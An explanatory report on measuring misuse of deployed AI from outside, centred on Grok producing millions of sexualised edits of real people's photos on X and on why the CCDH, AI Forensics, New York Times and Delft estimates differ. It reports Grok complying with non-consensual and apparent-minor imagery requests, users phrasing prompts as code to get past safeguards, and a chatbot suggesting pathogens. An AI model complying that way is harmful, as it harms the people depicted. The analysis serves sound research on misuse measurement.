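# Measuring the misuse of deployed AI models from outside the companies that run them

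## What outsiders are trying to measure, and what they cannot see

Misuse of an AI system means using it to harm someone, break the law or break its provider's rules. A fraudster who has a chatbot write love letters to victims is misusing it, and so is a pupil who uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate. Many widely used systems run on their providers' own computers, so providers can record each request in their usage logs. Researchers and journalists outside these companies seldom see the logs, so they work from the traces that misuse leaves elsewhere, such as social media posts, app-store figures, web traffic, adverts, criminal forums and reports to the authorities.

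Many policy decisions depend on the results. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out that people cite malicious use when they argue for restricting access to models, regulating them or halting their development, and that it is often unclear whether these worries overstate or understate the risk.

### What the logs contain

The simplest usage log is a table with one row for each exchange, recording the account, the time, the user's request (the prompt) and the model's answer. Some exchanges come from people typing into the provider's own app. Others come through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. The provider can use this table to count how many accounts asked for help with a scam and how often the model gave it. It can also tell whether a thousand such requests came from a thousand accounts or from one. The number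 of people who asked is harder to determine because one person can open several accounts, but the provider is still much better placed to estimate it than anyone outside.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed, and compared forecasts of how often new models would misbehave with how often they did in real use. It studied the models' behavior, not the users', but a provider could calculate rates of misuse from the same kind of data.

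A provider's logs are also incomplete. They contain the text of a political post that its model wrote, but not where the user published it or who read it. Goldstein and Sastry note that without this information, it is often hard to tell whether a single output is malicious. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, in which case no provider has a log of its use.

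### Five quantities that people confuse

Claims about AI misuse tend to run together five different quantities. Romance scams show how far apart they are.

| Quantity | The question for romance scams | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model write a convincing love letter from an invented suitor at all? | An expert trying it out |
| Test performance | How usable are its letters over many trials? | Repeated trials, graded to a fixed standard |
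| Request frequency | How often do users ask for such letters? | Usage logs |
| Compliance rate | What share of those requests does the model fulfil? | Usage logs; for prompts of the researcher's own choosing, a test account |
| Harm | How many people lose money, and how much? | Victims, banks, police |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts the evidence into three stages, which Goldstein and Sastry describe in detail. In the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether a system can do a particular harmful thing at all. In the performance stage, they measure how well the system does it. In the observed use stage, they look for people using the system to do it in the real world. Plausibility corresponds to capability in the table, performance corresponds to test performance, and observed use covers both request frequency and compliance. Harm is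 mostly outside the scheme, because CSET considers only the likelihood of misuse and leaves its severity to other research.

People can easily mistake one stage for the next. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers took notice, but the exercise showed only that this kind of misuse was plausible. Nobody had compared the chatbot with an ordinary web search, so it was still unclear whether the chatbot would really help an attacker.

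Drawing conclusions about observed use from model performance is just as risky. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes more than 20,000 trials on 14 text models, covering romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. On "actionability", meaning how directly a criminal could use the answer, 88.5% of responses scored low. Only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. These results are good evidence about the models, but they don't show that only 5 to 7% of fraudsters get what they want. AISI chose the prompts and the mix of models, whereas a real fraudster can switch from a model that refuses to one that doesn't.

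Request frequency can reverse the ranking from a test. In an invented example, model A fulfils 1% of requests for scam letters and model B fulfils all of them, so B looks far worse in testing. But if A receives a million such requests and B receives 5,000, A produces 10,000 scam letters and B produces 5,000. Testing cannot reveal this without the request counts, which are in the companies' logs.

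Analysts also cannot simply guess what people will ask for. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry therefore want observed use broken down by application (what exactly people do with the system), actor (who does it) and frequency. A terrorist group, for example, might use a chatbot for travel logistics and never ask it about chemistry.

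### Counts, rates and sampling frames

A count of cases alone is not enough to judge how frequent misuse is. That requires a rate, called the prevalence of misuse. It is the number of misuse cases (the numerator) divided by the total number of things that could have been cases (the denominator).

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine the problem in self-driving cars. American regulators collect crash reports from the companies that operate the cars, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so the raw counts reflect both how well the cars drive and how much. A study of Waymo's cars could account for distance because it had the mileage, 7.14 million miles without a human driver, but that figure came from the operator. Lin and colleagues see a general tension here, because the organisation with the most complete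 data on exposure often has an interest in the outcome. They don't dismiss operators' own studies, but they conclude that others need to see the definitions and assumptions and, where feasible, repeat the analysis.

A figure for the prevalence of AI misuse also means very little until its author says what it is a share of. Take an invented service with 100,000 accounts and a million requests in a week, of which 1,000 are misuse. The rate per request is 0.1%. If each of those 1,000 requests came from a different account, 1% of accounts were involved, which is ten times the rate per request. If a single account sent them all, the share of accounts is 0.001%, a hundred times smaller than the rate per request. In either case, a headline writer could truthfully report the share of requests or the share of accounts.

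Outsiders are also limited by their sampling frame, the set of items from which a sample could have been drawn. A sample of public posts, however large, contains no private messages. Insiders face this limit too. The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations came only from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded conversations with file attachments. People planning fraud might well be more likely than other users to opt out.

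Goldstein and Sastry point out that many cases of misuse go undetected, and if those differ systematically from the detected ones, the known cases give a skewed picture. Collecting more cases of the kind that already come to light may not help, and can make the skew worse.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

There are too many conversations to read by hand, so providers and outside researchers both use classifiers, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that label each item as misuse or not. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), for example, describes versions of its Claude model that run alongside users' conversations, each checking for a particular type of violation.

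Classifiers miss some real cases and flag some harmless items, and three measures describe these errors. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real cases. When real cases are rare, the share of items flagged by a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is far higher than the true prevalence.

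Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are misuse, a true rate of 1%. A classifier catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless items, which is 495. It therefore flags 590 items, or 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Its precision is 95 out of 590, about 16%, so roughly five of every six flags are false alarms. The estimate is this far off because misuse is rare. If half the items were misuse, the same classifier would flag exactly 50%.

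If the error rates are known, one can undo the distortion. The flagged items are the real cases caught plus the harmless items wrongly flagged:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

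The measured rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, and the true rate is the prevalence. In the example, (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.9 = 0.01, which recovers the 1%. (The formula needs a classifier that does better than chance, so that the bottom line is above zero.)

The correction is fragile because researchers first have to estimate the sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the researchers in the example believe that specificity is 96% when it is really 95%. The formula returns 2.1%, double the true rate. If they believe it is 94%, they get a negative number. An error of one percentage point is easy to make, since a hand check of 500 harmless items would leave a standard error of about that size. The error rates also have to hold for the items being measured, and a classifier tuned on English text prompts may do much worse on Portuguese ones.

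Outsiders who have only the flagged items can check precision by reading some of them. To estimate recall, they also need a random sample of the unflagged items, because those include the missed cases.

### What companies publish

Companies publish selected case reports, counts of enforcement actions and, occasionally, a rate. In one case report, covered in Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI described banning romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. Companies generally do not publish the total to compare a count with, a definition precise enough for someone else to apply, or a random sample of conversations that outsiders could label themselves.

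*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses misuse incidents and statistics on how it enforces its rules. The companies averaged 25% on usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The average overall score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, but some of that fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and credited the leading ones with significant progress in sharing usage information. It also found that providers report child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but that the public cannot tell how common any other kind of misuse is.

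Anthropic's figures on banned accounts show that a count on its own is weak evidence of how much misuse occurs. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half, and a July update from Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Bans rose about sixteenfold in a year, but misuse of Claude may not have risen as much. In August 2025 the company named only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban, and by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. The stated grounds did not change again before July, so the last, nearly eightfold jump must have another cause, such as more misuse, better detection or a wave of automated sign-ups. The January page does not give the total number of accounts or a breakdown by type of misuse, which might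 help to identify the cause.

The same page reports 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 succeeded. That is about 3% of appeals and 0.1% of bans. Neither figure measures what share of bans were correct, because nobody knows how many of the users who never appealed had done nothing wrong.

Counts of reported CSAM have similar problems. US companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline. Anthropic's count rose from 613 items in the first half of 2025 to 5,005 in the second. For the first period, the company mentions only matching uploads against known images; for the second, it also mentions classifiers, so at least some of the rise could come from better detection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. In notes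 to the earlier figure, OpenAI explains that several reports can concern the same user or the same image, so dividing reports by users would not give the share of users who offend.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers to publish reports on content moderation, but these cover even less. Anthropic's covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the act, from May to December 2025, and OpenAI's covers only activity inside the EU. A researcher cannot calculate a rate by combining either report with the companies' worldwide counts.

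## Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026: estimates from public posts

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which then owned the social network X. Users can mention its account, @Grok, under any post on X to ask a question or request a picture, and it replies publicly in the same thread. In late December 2025, users began asking @Grok in huge numbers to alter photos of women, with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and it often did.

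Outsiders had no usage logs and couldn't see what people asked Grok to do in private, but every picture it posted on X came from one public account, so they could collect and count those pictures. At least seven groups tried this within about three weeks. Their estimates range from one sexualised image a minute to 190, and much of the difference comes from how each group collected and labelled the images.

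*Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) dates the launch of the image-editing feature to 29 December. Interest surged two days later, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The article's totals come from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. @Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise.

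X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ). On 14 January it announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website.

### Counts without a total

One of the earliest figures came from Copyleaks, a company that makes tools for detecting AI-generated content. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, quotes its estimate for 31 December of "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute in the observed image stream". Copyleaks called this conservative, and it almost certainly was, since later estimates put the average for the following days above 100 a minute. The figure is best read as a minimum because it covers only the images Copyleaks saw. If Copyleaks saw one image in a hundred, the figure would be a hundred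 times too low.

Nana Nwachukwu, a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin, collected individual posts in the *TfGBV-Grok Dataset* (Nwachukwu, 2026), which has 565 records. News reports of "almost 500 cases" evidently refer to the 481 in which a user directly asks Grok for an intimate image of someone. The other 84 include 48 in which users share prompts that work, seven that are victims' accounts, and six that have nothing to do with the abuse. The collection is useful for studying how people phrase such requests, including the few who wrote them as computer code to get past Grok's safeguards. Nwachukwu warns that it may not represent the full scope of the problem, and it can't be used to estimate how many such requests Grok received.

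*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers a single hour, from 10:59 to 11:59 on 7 January. CIR found 1,641 requests for images and analysed 1,625 of them, of which 1,168 concerned women and 457 concerned men. It classed 98% of the requests about women as sexualised, and 66% of those about men. These shares are not reliable measures of prevalence, because limits on X's API meant CIR had to search by keyword, which it acknowledges biased the selection. A search for words about undressing will mostly return requests for undressing, and will miss many other requests. From 31 December to 8 January @Grok posted an average of about 20,000 images an hour, so unless 7 January was an unusually quiet day, the requests CIR found were equivalent to less than a tenth of an hour's output.

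### Samples of Grok's images

To estimate what share of Grok's images are bad, researchers need to collect images without first searching for bad ones. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes an early attempt by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 2 January, it gathered 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, then labelled whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. By these labels, 53% of all the images showed someone in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

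Bouchaud reports that a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. A check of that size can reveal a badly broken classifier, but its sampling error is about ten percentage points either way for a share near 53%. It could have missed an error if the true share of minimal attire was 47% or 59%.

Grok's output rose so steeply on 31 December that a sample drawn in proportion to volume would consist largely of images from the last two days of the period. The 53% may reflect New Year's Eve and New Year's Day more than Christmas week.

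AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, after the paywall went up, and found that the share in minimal attire was below 10% (*AI-generated Image Abuse*, 2026). It takes this as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place. That is plausible, but the mix of users had also changed, with verified users accounting for 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them after it. If paying users had always asked for different things, the share would have changed even without a new filter, and the two measurements can't separate these explanations.

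The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh looked at 24 hours of Grok's images on X, from 5 to 6 January. Bloomberg published the result, and The Star reprinted the story as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). Oh found about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", compared with an average of 79 an hour on the other top five websites for such material. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The story doesn't describe a classifier or a manual check.

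Oh's two figures are hard to reconcile with the Tweet Binder total. If 6,700 images were 85% of an hour's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, well under half the nine-day average of 20,000. Perhaps 5 January was a slow day, or the 85% refers to some other period. Oh's collection may also have missed more than half of Grok's posts, in which case 6,700 an hour is too low.

The New York Times had by far the largest sample. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that @Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not. The reporters then reviewed a selection of posts by hand. They estimated "conservatively" that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posts, contained sexualised imagery of women.

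Requiring both models to flag an image helps explain why the estimate would be conservative, since a real case goes uncounted if either model misses it. If each model caught 90% of real cases and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would catch only 81%. False alarms would raise the estimate, though the manual review presumably reduced that risk. The review could also reveal missed cases only if the reporters looked at images that the models had not flagged.

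### How CCDH arrived at three million

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over an earlier collection of data from X. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) outlines the method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million that @Grok posted publicly between 29 December and 8 January, and classified the sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, including 101 of people who were likely children.

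The extrapolation is simple. CCDH divided each count by 20,000 and multiplied by the total number of images:

$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.00 \text{ million}$$

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

CCDH's published estimates, 3,002,712 and 23,338, both imply a total of about 4,621,300 images, so the arithmetic is consistent. The total is also close to the one in the New York Times. Adding two days at the December rate to Tweet Binder's 4.4 million gives a little under 4.5 million, about 3% less than CCDH's total. This agreement would be less impressive if both totals came from the same supplier.

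A random sample will rarely have exactly the same share of sexualised images as the whole collection. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images from a total of *N*, the 95% range extends on either side of the estimate by

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \times N$$

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the part before *N* is 0.0066, or two thirds of a percentage point. Multiplying this by 4.62 million gives a margin of about 30,000 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million sexualised images. For the images of children, *p* is 0.00505 and the margin is about 4,500, which gives a range of 18,800 to 27,900. This margin is 19% of the estimate, compared with 1% for sexualised images overall, because the estimate is based on only 101 images.

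The 20,000 images were plenty for the main estimate, because hardly anyone would have needed a more precise one. A sample ten times larger would have narrowed the range from 30,000 either way to about 10,000.

### Why the sampling range is too narrow

The range of 30,000 assumes that CCDH labelled every image correctly. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on the site Creati.ai, reports that the AI-assisted process had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number:

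$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An F1 score of 95% doesn't show whether the classifier flags too many images or too few. The true number of cases is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall are both 95%, the errors cancel and three million is right. But a classifier with 100% recall and 90.5% precision also has an F1 score of 95%, and then the true figure is 2.7 million. If recall is 90.5% and precision is 100%, it is 3.3 million. The estimate could therefore be off by about 300,000 images in either direction, ten times the sampling error.

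Manual checking could reduce this. A CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed", but the results table describes an "AI-assisted analysis". Neither phrase shows how many of the 20,000 images a person looked at.

Labelling mistakes distort the estimate for children more, because those images are rare. If the process had wrongly labelled one in 400 of the other images as a sexualised image of a child, about 50 of the 101 would be false alarms. Careful manual review would remove most of them, but reviewers couldn't tell whether an invented or altered face belongs to someone of 17 or 19.

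AI Forensics' sample was the same size but gives a much lower number. Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud reports that a manual search of those found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%. Applied to CCDH's total, the lower share would give about 6,900 images instead of 23,300. Chance alone can't explain a gap between 30 and 101. The samples cover different periods, and CCDH's definition included sexual poses and boys as well as girls in little clothing. Some of the gap may also come from children whom Gemini misclassified as adults, since nobody checked those images. Both numbers are only rough indications, but both samples establish that Grok made such images and posted them in public.

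The largest differences between the estimates come from what each group counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes CCDH's definition, which covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", or sexual fluids. Under this definition, a degrading picture of a politician covered in white fluid and a realistic picture of Musk in a bikini each count as one sexualized image.

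Applying each group's share to the same total of 4.62 million images shows how much could turn on the choice:

| Group | Dates of images | What it counted | Share | Share of 4.62 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women, estimated conservatively | At least 41% | 1.9 million |
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December–1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | 2.4 million |
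| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including swimwear | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January, apparently | Sexualised images | 85% | 3.9 million |

The estimates differ by two million images. Definitions don't explain the whole gap, because the dates and classifiers also varied. Sampling error explains almost none of it. The New York Times estimate of 1.8 million images is more than a million below CCDH's, but its sampling error was only about 6,000 images if the newspaper drew its 525,000 images at random.

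Part of that gap between 65% and 41% arises because the newspaper counted only images of women. If women made up 81% of CCDH's sexualised images, as they did of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' sample, sexualised images of women would be about 53% of CCDH's total. That would account for about half of the gap. The rest could come from the newspaper's cautious method, or from ordinary bikini pictures that CCDH's definition includes but a model that detects sexual content might not flag.

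A broad definition can be reasonable. A woman who posts a work portrait and finds that a stranger has replied with a version of her in a bikini has a real grievance, even though a holiday photo of her in the same bikini would bother nobody. A narrow focus on sexual content can also miss abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of an AI image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, which any of the definitions in the table might miss. A classifier can detect clothing but not whether the person pictured consented, which is usually what makes the image wrong.

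### What the totals leave out

None of these groups could determine whether the people shown in the images it counted had consented. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that CCDH's report did not give the number of images made without consent. CCDH also did not look at users' prompts. As Engadget points out, the estimate therefore mixes edited photos of real people with images that Grok made from text alone, which may not show anyone who exists.

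The evidence is mixed on how often people asked Grok to undress their own pictures rather than someone else's. Indicator observed that by the second week of January, adult content creators making such requests about their own pictures accounted for a "sizable part" of the visible feed, and that some of those creators were themselves AI-generated. But Bouchaud found that when someone mentioned @Grok in a reply, the post they were replying to belonged to a different person 97.5% of the time. That fits the accounts of strangers targeting women's photos. However, the figure covers every kind of mention, including people asking Grok to check a fact, and perhaps only a quarter of mentions were requests for images, so the percentage for requests to undress someone could be higher or lower.

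Reading the prompts would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) read them for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* and estimated that about 3% of Grok's image conversations in February and March involved non-consensual intimate imagery. They say they could not verify whether a user was the person in the photo.

The totals also count images rather than victims. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend at a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another then had it replace the bikini with dental floss. That made two images of one victim. Three million images could therefore involve far fewer than three million people, and no group published an estimate of the number of victims.

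The CCDH and AI Forensics figures also leave out any images that disappeared before the samples were taken, so they depend on when collection happened. Gilmour reports CCDH's finding that only 29 of its 101 sexualised images of children were still publicly accessible in posts on X on 15 January. If the worst images tend to disappear fastest, the samples look milder than Grok's real output.

The main limitation is that these estimates cover only posts on X. People could also use Grok privately through its app and website, and the little evidence from there suggests more extreme material. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. But its brief doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for all private use. After the paywall went up on X,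 a CIR staff member got the website to edit a childhood photo of themselves to show them in a bikini, without providing any identification. This test proves that the website would make such an image, but not how often people asked for one.

The fall to below 10% in mid-January applies only to @Grok's public posts, because the data don't include private use. Someone who was refused on X could try again on the website, and the public data would look the same as if they had given up.

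### How "sexualised" became "non-consensual"

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news coverage. Its entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, repeats CCDH's estimate as "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". CCDH's data could not support the word "non-consensual", because the estimate covered how many images showed certain clothing, poses or fluids, not how many were made without the consent of the people shown. The monitor marks the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the OECD's official view, but someone might still look up the figure there a year later.

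People made similar changes without an AI's help. MLex's headline and heise online's *Analyses* both call the images "deepfakes", a word that usually implies a real person's likeness. Fontana and colleagues, who are careful about consent in their own data, describe the millions of images in CCDH's estimate as "of real people", although CCDH had not separated edited photos from images of invented people. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* lists the 23,000 images of children as "CSAM instances", but CCDH's definition includes ordinary swimwear and so does not match that legal category. CCDH's own rhetoric made such slips easy, as when its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, presented the figures by calling Grok "a factory for the production of sexual abuse material".

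AI Forensics misdescribed its own data in a policy brief. Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok for any reason, and found that at least a quarter of them asked for an image. Two weeks later, the brief described all 50,000 as posts "prompting Grok for image generation".

Some errors overstated the problem, but Indicator understated Oh's finding by a factor of 24 when it reported 6,700 images an hour as 6,700 in 24 hours.

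## Grok on X, February to March 2026: why a later study found 3 percent

The January counts end at about the time X began to restrict Grok. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied @Grok's activity from 19 February to 27 March 2026. By then X had put image generation behind a paywall and said that @Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The team estimated that about 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image involved non-consensual intimate imagery, whereas CCDH had classed 65% of Grok's images around New Year as sexualised.

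The two studies counted different things in different ways, so the difference between their figures does not mean that abuse fell by 95% or that one of the figures must be wrong.

### Ten accounts and a public page

X had turned down the researchers' request for data, so they created ten research accounts. These accounts loaded the public page that lists @Grok's replies at random times and saved the conversations they found. This method, called polling, produced 2.04 million conversations containing 5.9 million posts over 37 days.

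Polling also collects harmless conversations, such as requests for fact-checks and cartoon dogs, unlike a keyword search such as CIR's, so the team could work out what share of the captured conversations was abusive.

But nobody outside X knows what fraction of Grok's conversations the ten accounts caught. Unlike CCDH, the Delft team had no total to multiply its sample share by, so its count of confirmed cases is a minimum. The real number would be about twice as high if the accounts caught half of all image conversations, and about ten times as high if they caught a tenth.

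Polling can also skew the sample. If each visit returns roughly the same number of recent replies, visits at random times will over-represent quiet hours, when those replies are a larger share of what Grok posts. The sample also misses anything that X or a user deleted before the next visit.

Only 51,477 of the 2.04 million conversations, or 2.5%, included an image generated by Grok. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning @Grok were requests for one. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since one counts images made and the other images requested, but one would expect a large drop after a paywall.

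The cases the team confirmed make up 3% of the conversations with an image, but less than 0.1% of all the conversations it collected.

### From 51,477 conversations to 1,469

The researchers counted a conversation as a case if a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it. They narrowed the collection down in stages:

| Stage | Conversations | Share of those analysed |
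|---|---|---|
| Grok generated an image | 51,477 | |
| The images and other media were still retrievable | 50,041 | 100% |
| An AI model flagged both a request and Grok's compliance | 2,643 | 5.28% |
| A person confirmed both | 1,526 | 3.05% |
| The user wrote about someone else, not themselves | 1,469 | 2.94% |

The model was Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that the team ran on its own computers. The team used it to classify each conversation, based on the text and any available images, by whether the user had requested such imagery and whether Grok had complied. A human annotator then reviewed all 2,643 conversations that the model had classified as meeting both criteria.

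The annotator confirmed 1,526 of the items the model flagged, so the model's precision was about 58%. With the model's labels alone, the study would have reported a rate of 5.3% instead of 3.05%.

Fontana and colleagues report a range of 2.94% to 3.05%. The two ends differ only in whether they include 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so the range is not a margin of error. Those users may have consented to the image, or may have been lying about who they were. Writing "her" instead of "me" doesn't prove a lack of consent either, so the researchers treat the wording only as a proxy for consent.

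### How far to trust the labels

Before the full review, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of which the model had flagged. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A kappa of 0 means the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. The scores were 0.725 for whether the user had made such a request and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied. Since roughly a third of the sample were real cases, these scores mean any two annotators gave the same answer about 88% of the time. They disagreed about whether an image was intimate, and sometimes couldn't tell whether the person in it was real or whether the "before" and "after" pictures showed the same person.

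Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, because the team wanted to limit how many people had to see disturbing material. That's a good reason, but the headline figure therefore depends on one person's idea of what counts as intimate. The paper warns that the agreement scores don't establish that one annotator's judgments would match the others'.

The 200 conversations do offer some reassurance. The model's recall for Grok's compliance was 0.983, which in a sample this small almost certainly means that the model missed one real case and caught 57 to 59. The majority of three annotators therefore upheld about 58% of the 100 flagged conversations, almost exactly the share of all 2,643 that the single annotator upheld.

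The same recall figure is much weaker support for the researchers' conclusion that the model missed few cases. Half of their test sample consisted of flagged conversations, compared with 5% of the full collection, so each unflagged conversation in the sample stands for 474 in the collection and each flagged one for only 26. One missed case among 100 unflagged conversations therefore suggests about 474 missed cases in total, which would lower the model's recall from 98% to about 76%.

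To include the missed cases, one can add the two groups together. If *m* is the share of unflagged conversations that are real cases,

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{1{,}526}{50{,}041} + \frac{47{,}398}{50{,}041} \times m \approx 3.05\% + 0.947 \times m$$

With *m* at 1%, the prevalence is 4.0%. But this estimate of *m* is imprecise because it rests on one case in a random sample of 100. The 95% range for *m* is 0.03% to 5.4%, which gives a prevalence between 3.1% and 8.2%. A prevalence near 8.2% is unlikely, but the sample doesn't rule it out.

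If *m* is close to 1%, reading about 1,500 unflagged conversations instead of 100 would have reduced this uncertainty to roughly half a percentage point either way. It would also have been easier on the annotators than the main review, since nearly all unflagged conversations are harmless.

The 1,436 conversations whose media had disappeared are another gap. The rate among all 51,477 conversations would be 2.96% if none of the 1,436 were cases and 5.75% if all of them were. The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, though abusive images may well disappear more often than harmless ones.

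### Who asked, and whom they targeted

The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the 19,998 people in the collection who asked Grok for an image. Most of them (669) account for one case each. The other 170 account for 857 cases, or 56%, and the nine most active users account for 309. Without those nine, the study's rate would have been about 2.4% instead of 3.05%. The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of only 0.15 percentage points, but it assumes that conversations are independent, which is a poor assumption when nine users can move the result by four times that much.

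The real concentration is probably higher, because a user who made five such requests could easily appear only once in an incomplete collection. CIR also found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse in its data from 7 January, so the pattern seems to predate the restrictions.

Fontana and colleagues suggest that restrictions on repeat requesters could reduce the problem without eliminating it. In their data, if X had banned each user after a first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), assuming nobody opened a new account. The other 55% were users' first recorded cases.

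About 86% of the conversations targeted one person. The researchers used Qwen3.5 to describe the targets, and it labelled 81% of them as feminine-presenting and 19% as masculine-presenting. In a check of 200 targets, these labels matched human judgment 99.5% of the time.

The figures on how famous the targets were are much weaker. The model classed 25% as content creators, 24% as celebrities, 23% as private individuals, and the rest as politicians, adult creators and others. But it chose the right category only 52% of the time, and the human annotators often disagreed (kappa = 0.44). It's hard to tell a private person from a minor influencer using a photo and a short profile. The researchers call the 23% conservative because some people in other categories may be private individuals. But some people classed as private may also belong in other categories, so it is safer to say only that a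 good number of the targets were private individuals.

The two people the model named most often each appeared in 28 conversations, less than 2% of the total. Donald Trump appeared in 20, and one of the study's examples is a request to put him in a gothic bunny costume. So even this fairly strict definition includes some images that many people would call mockery.

### Why 3% and 65% can both be right

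The two studies differ in at least five ways:

| | CCDH | Fontana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 65% | 3% |
| Period | 29 December to 8 January, before the restrictions | 19 February to 27 March, after them |
| What counted | Any photorealistic sexualised image of a person, including swimwear | An explicit request for an intimate image of a real person, which Grok fulfilled |
| Unit | One image | One conversation |
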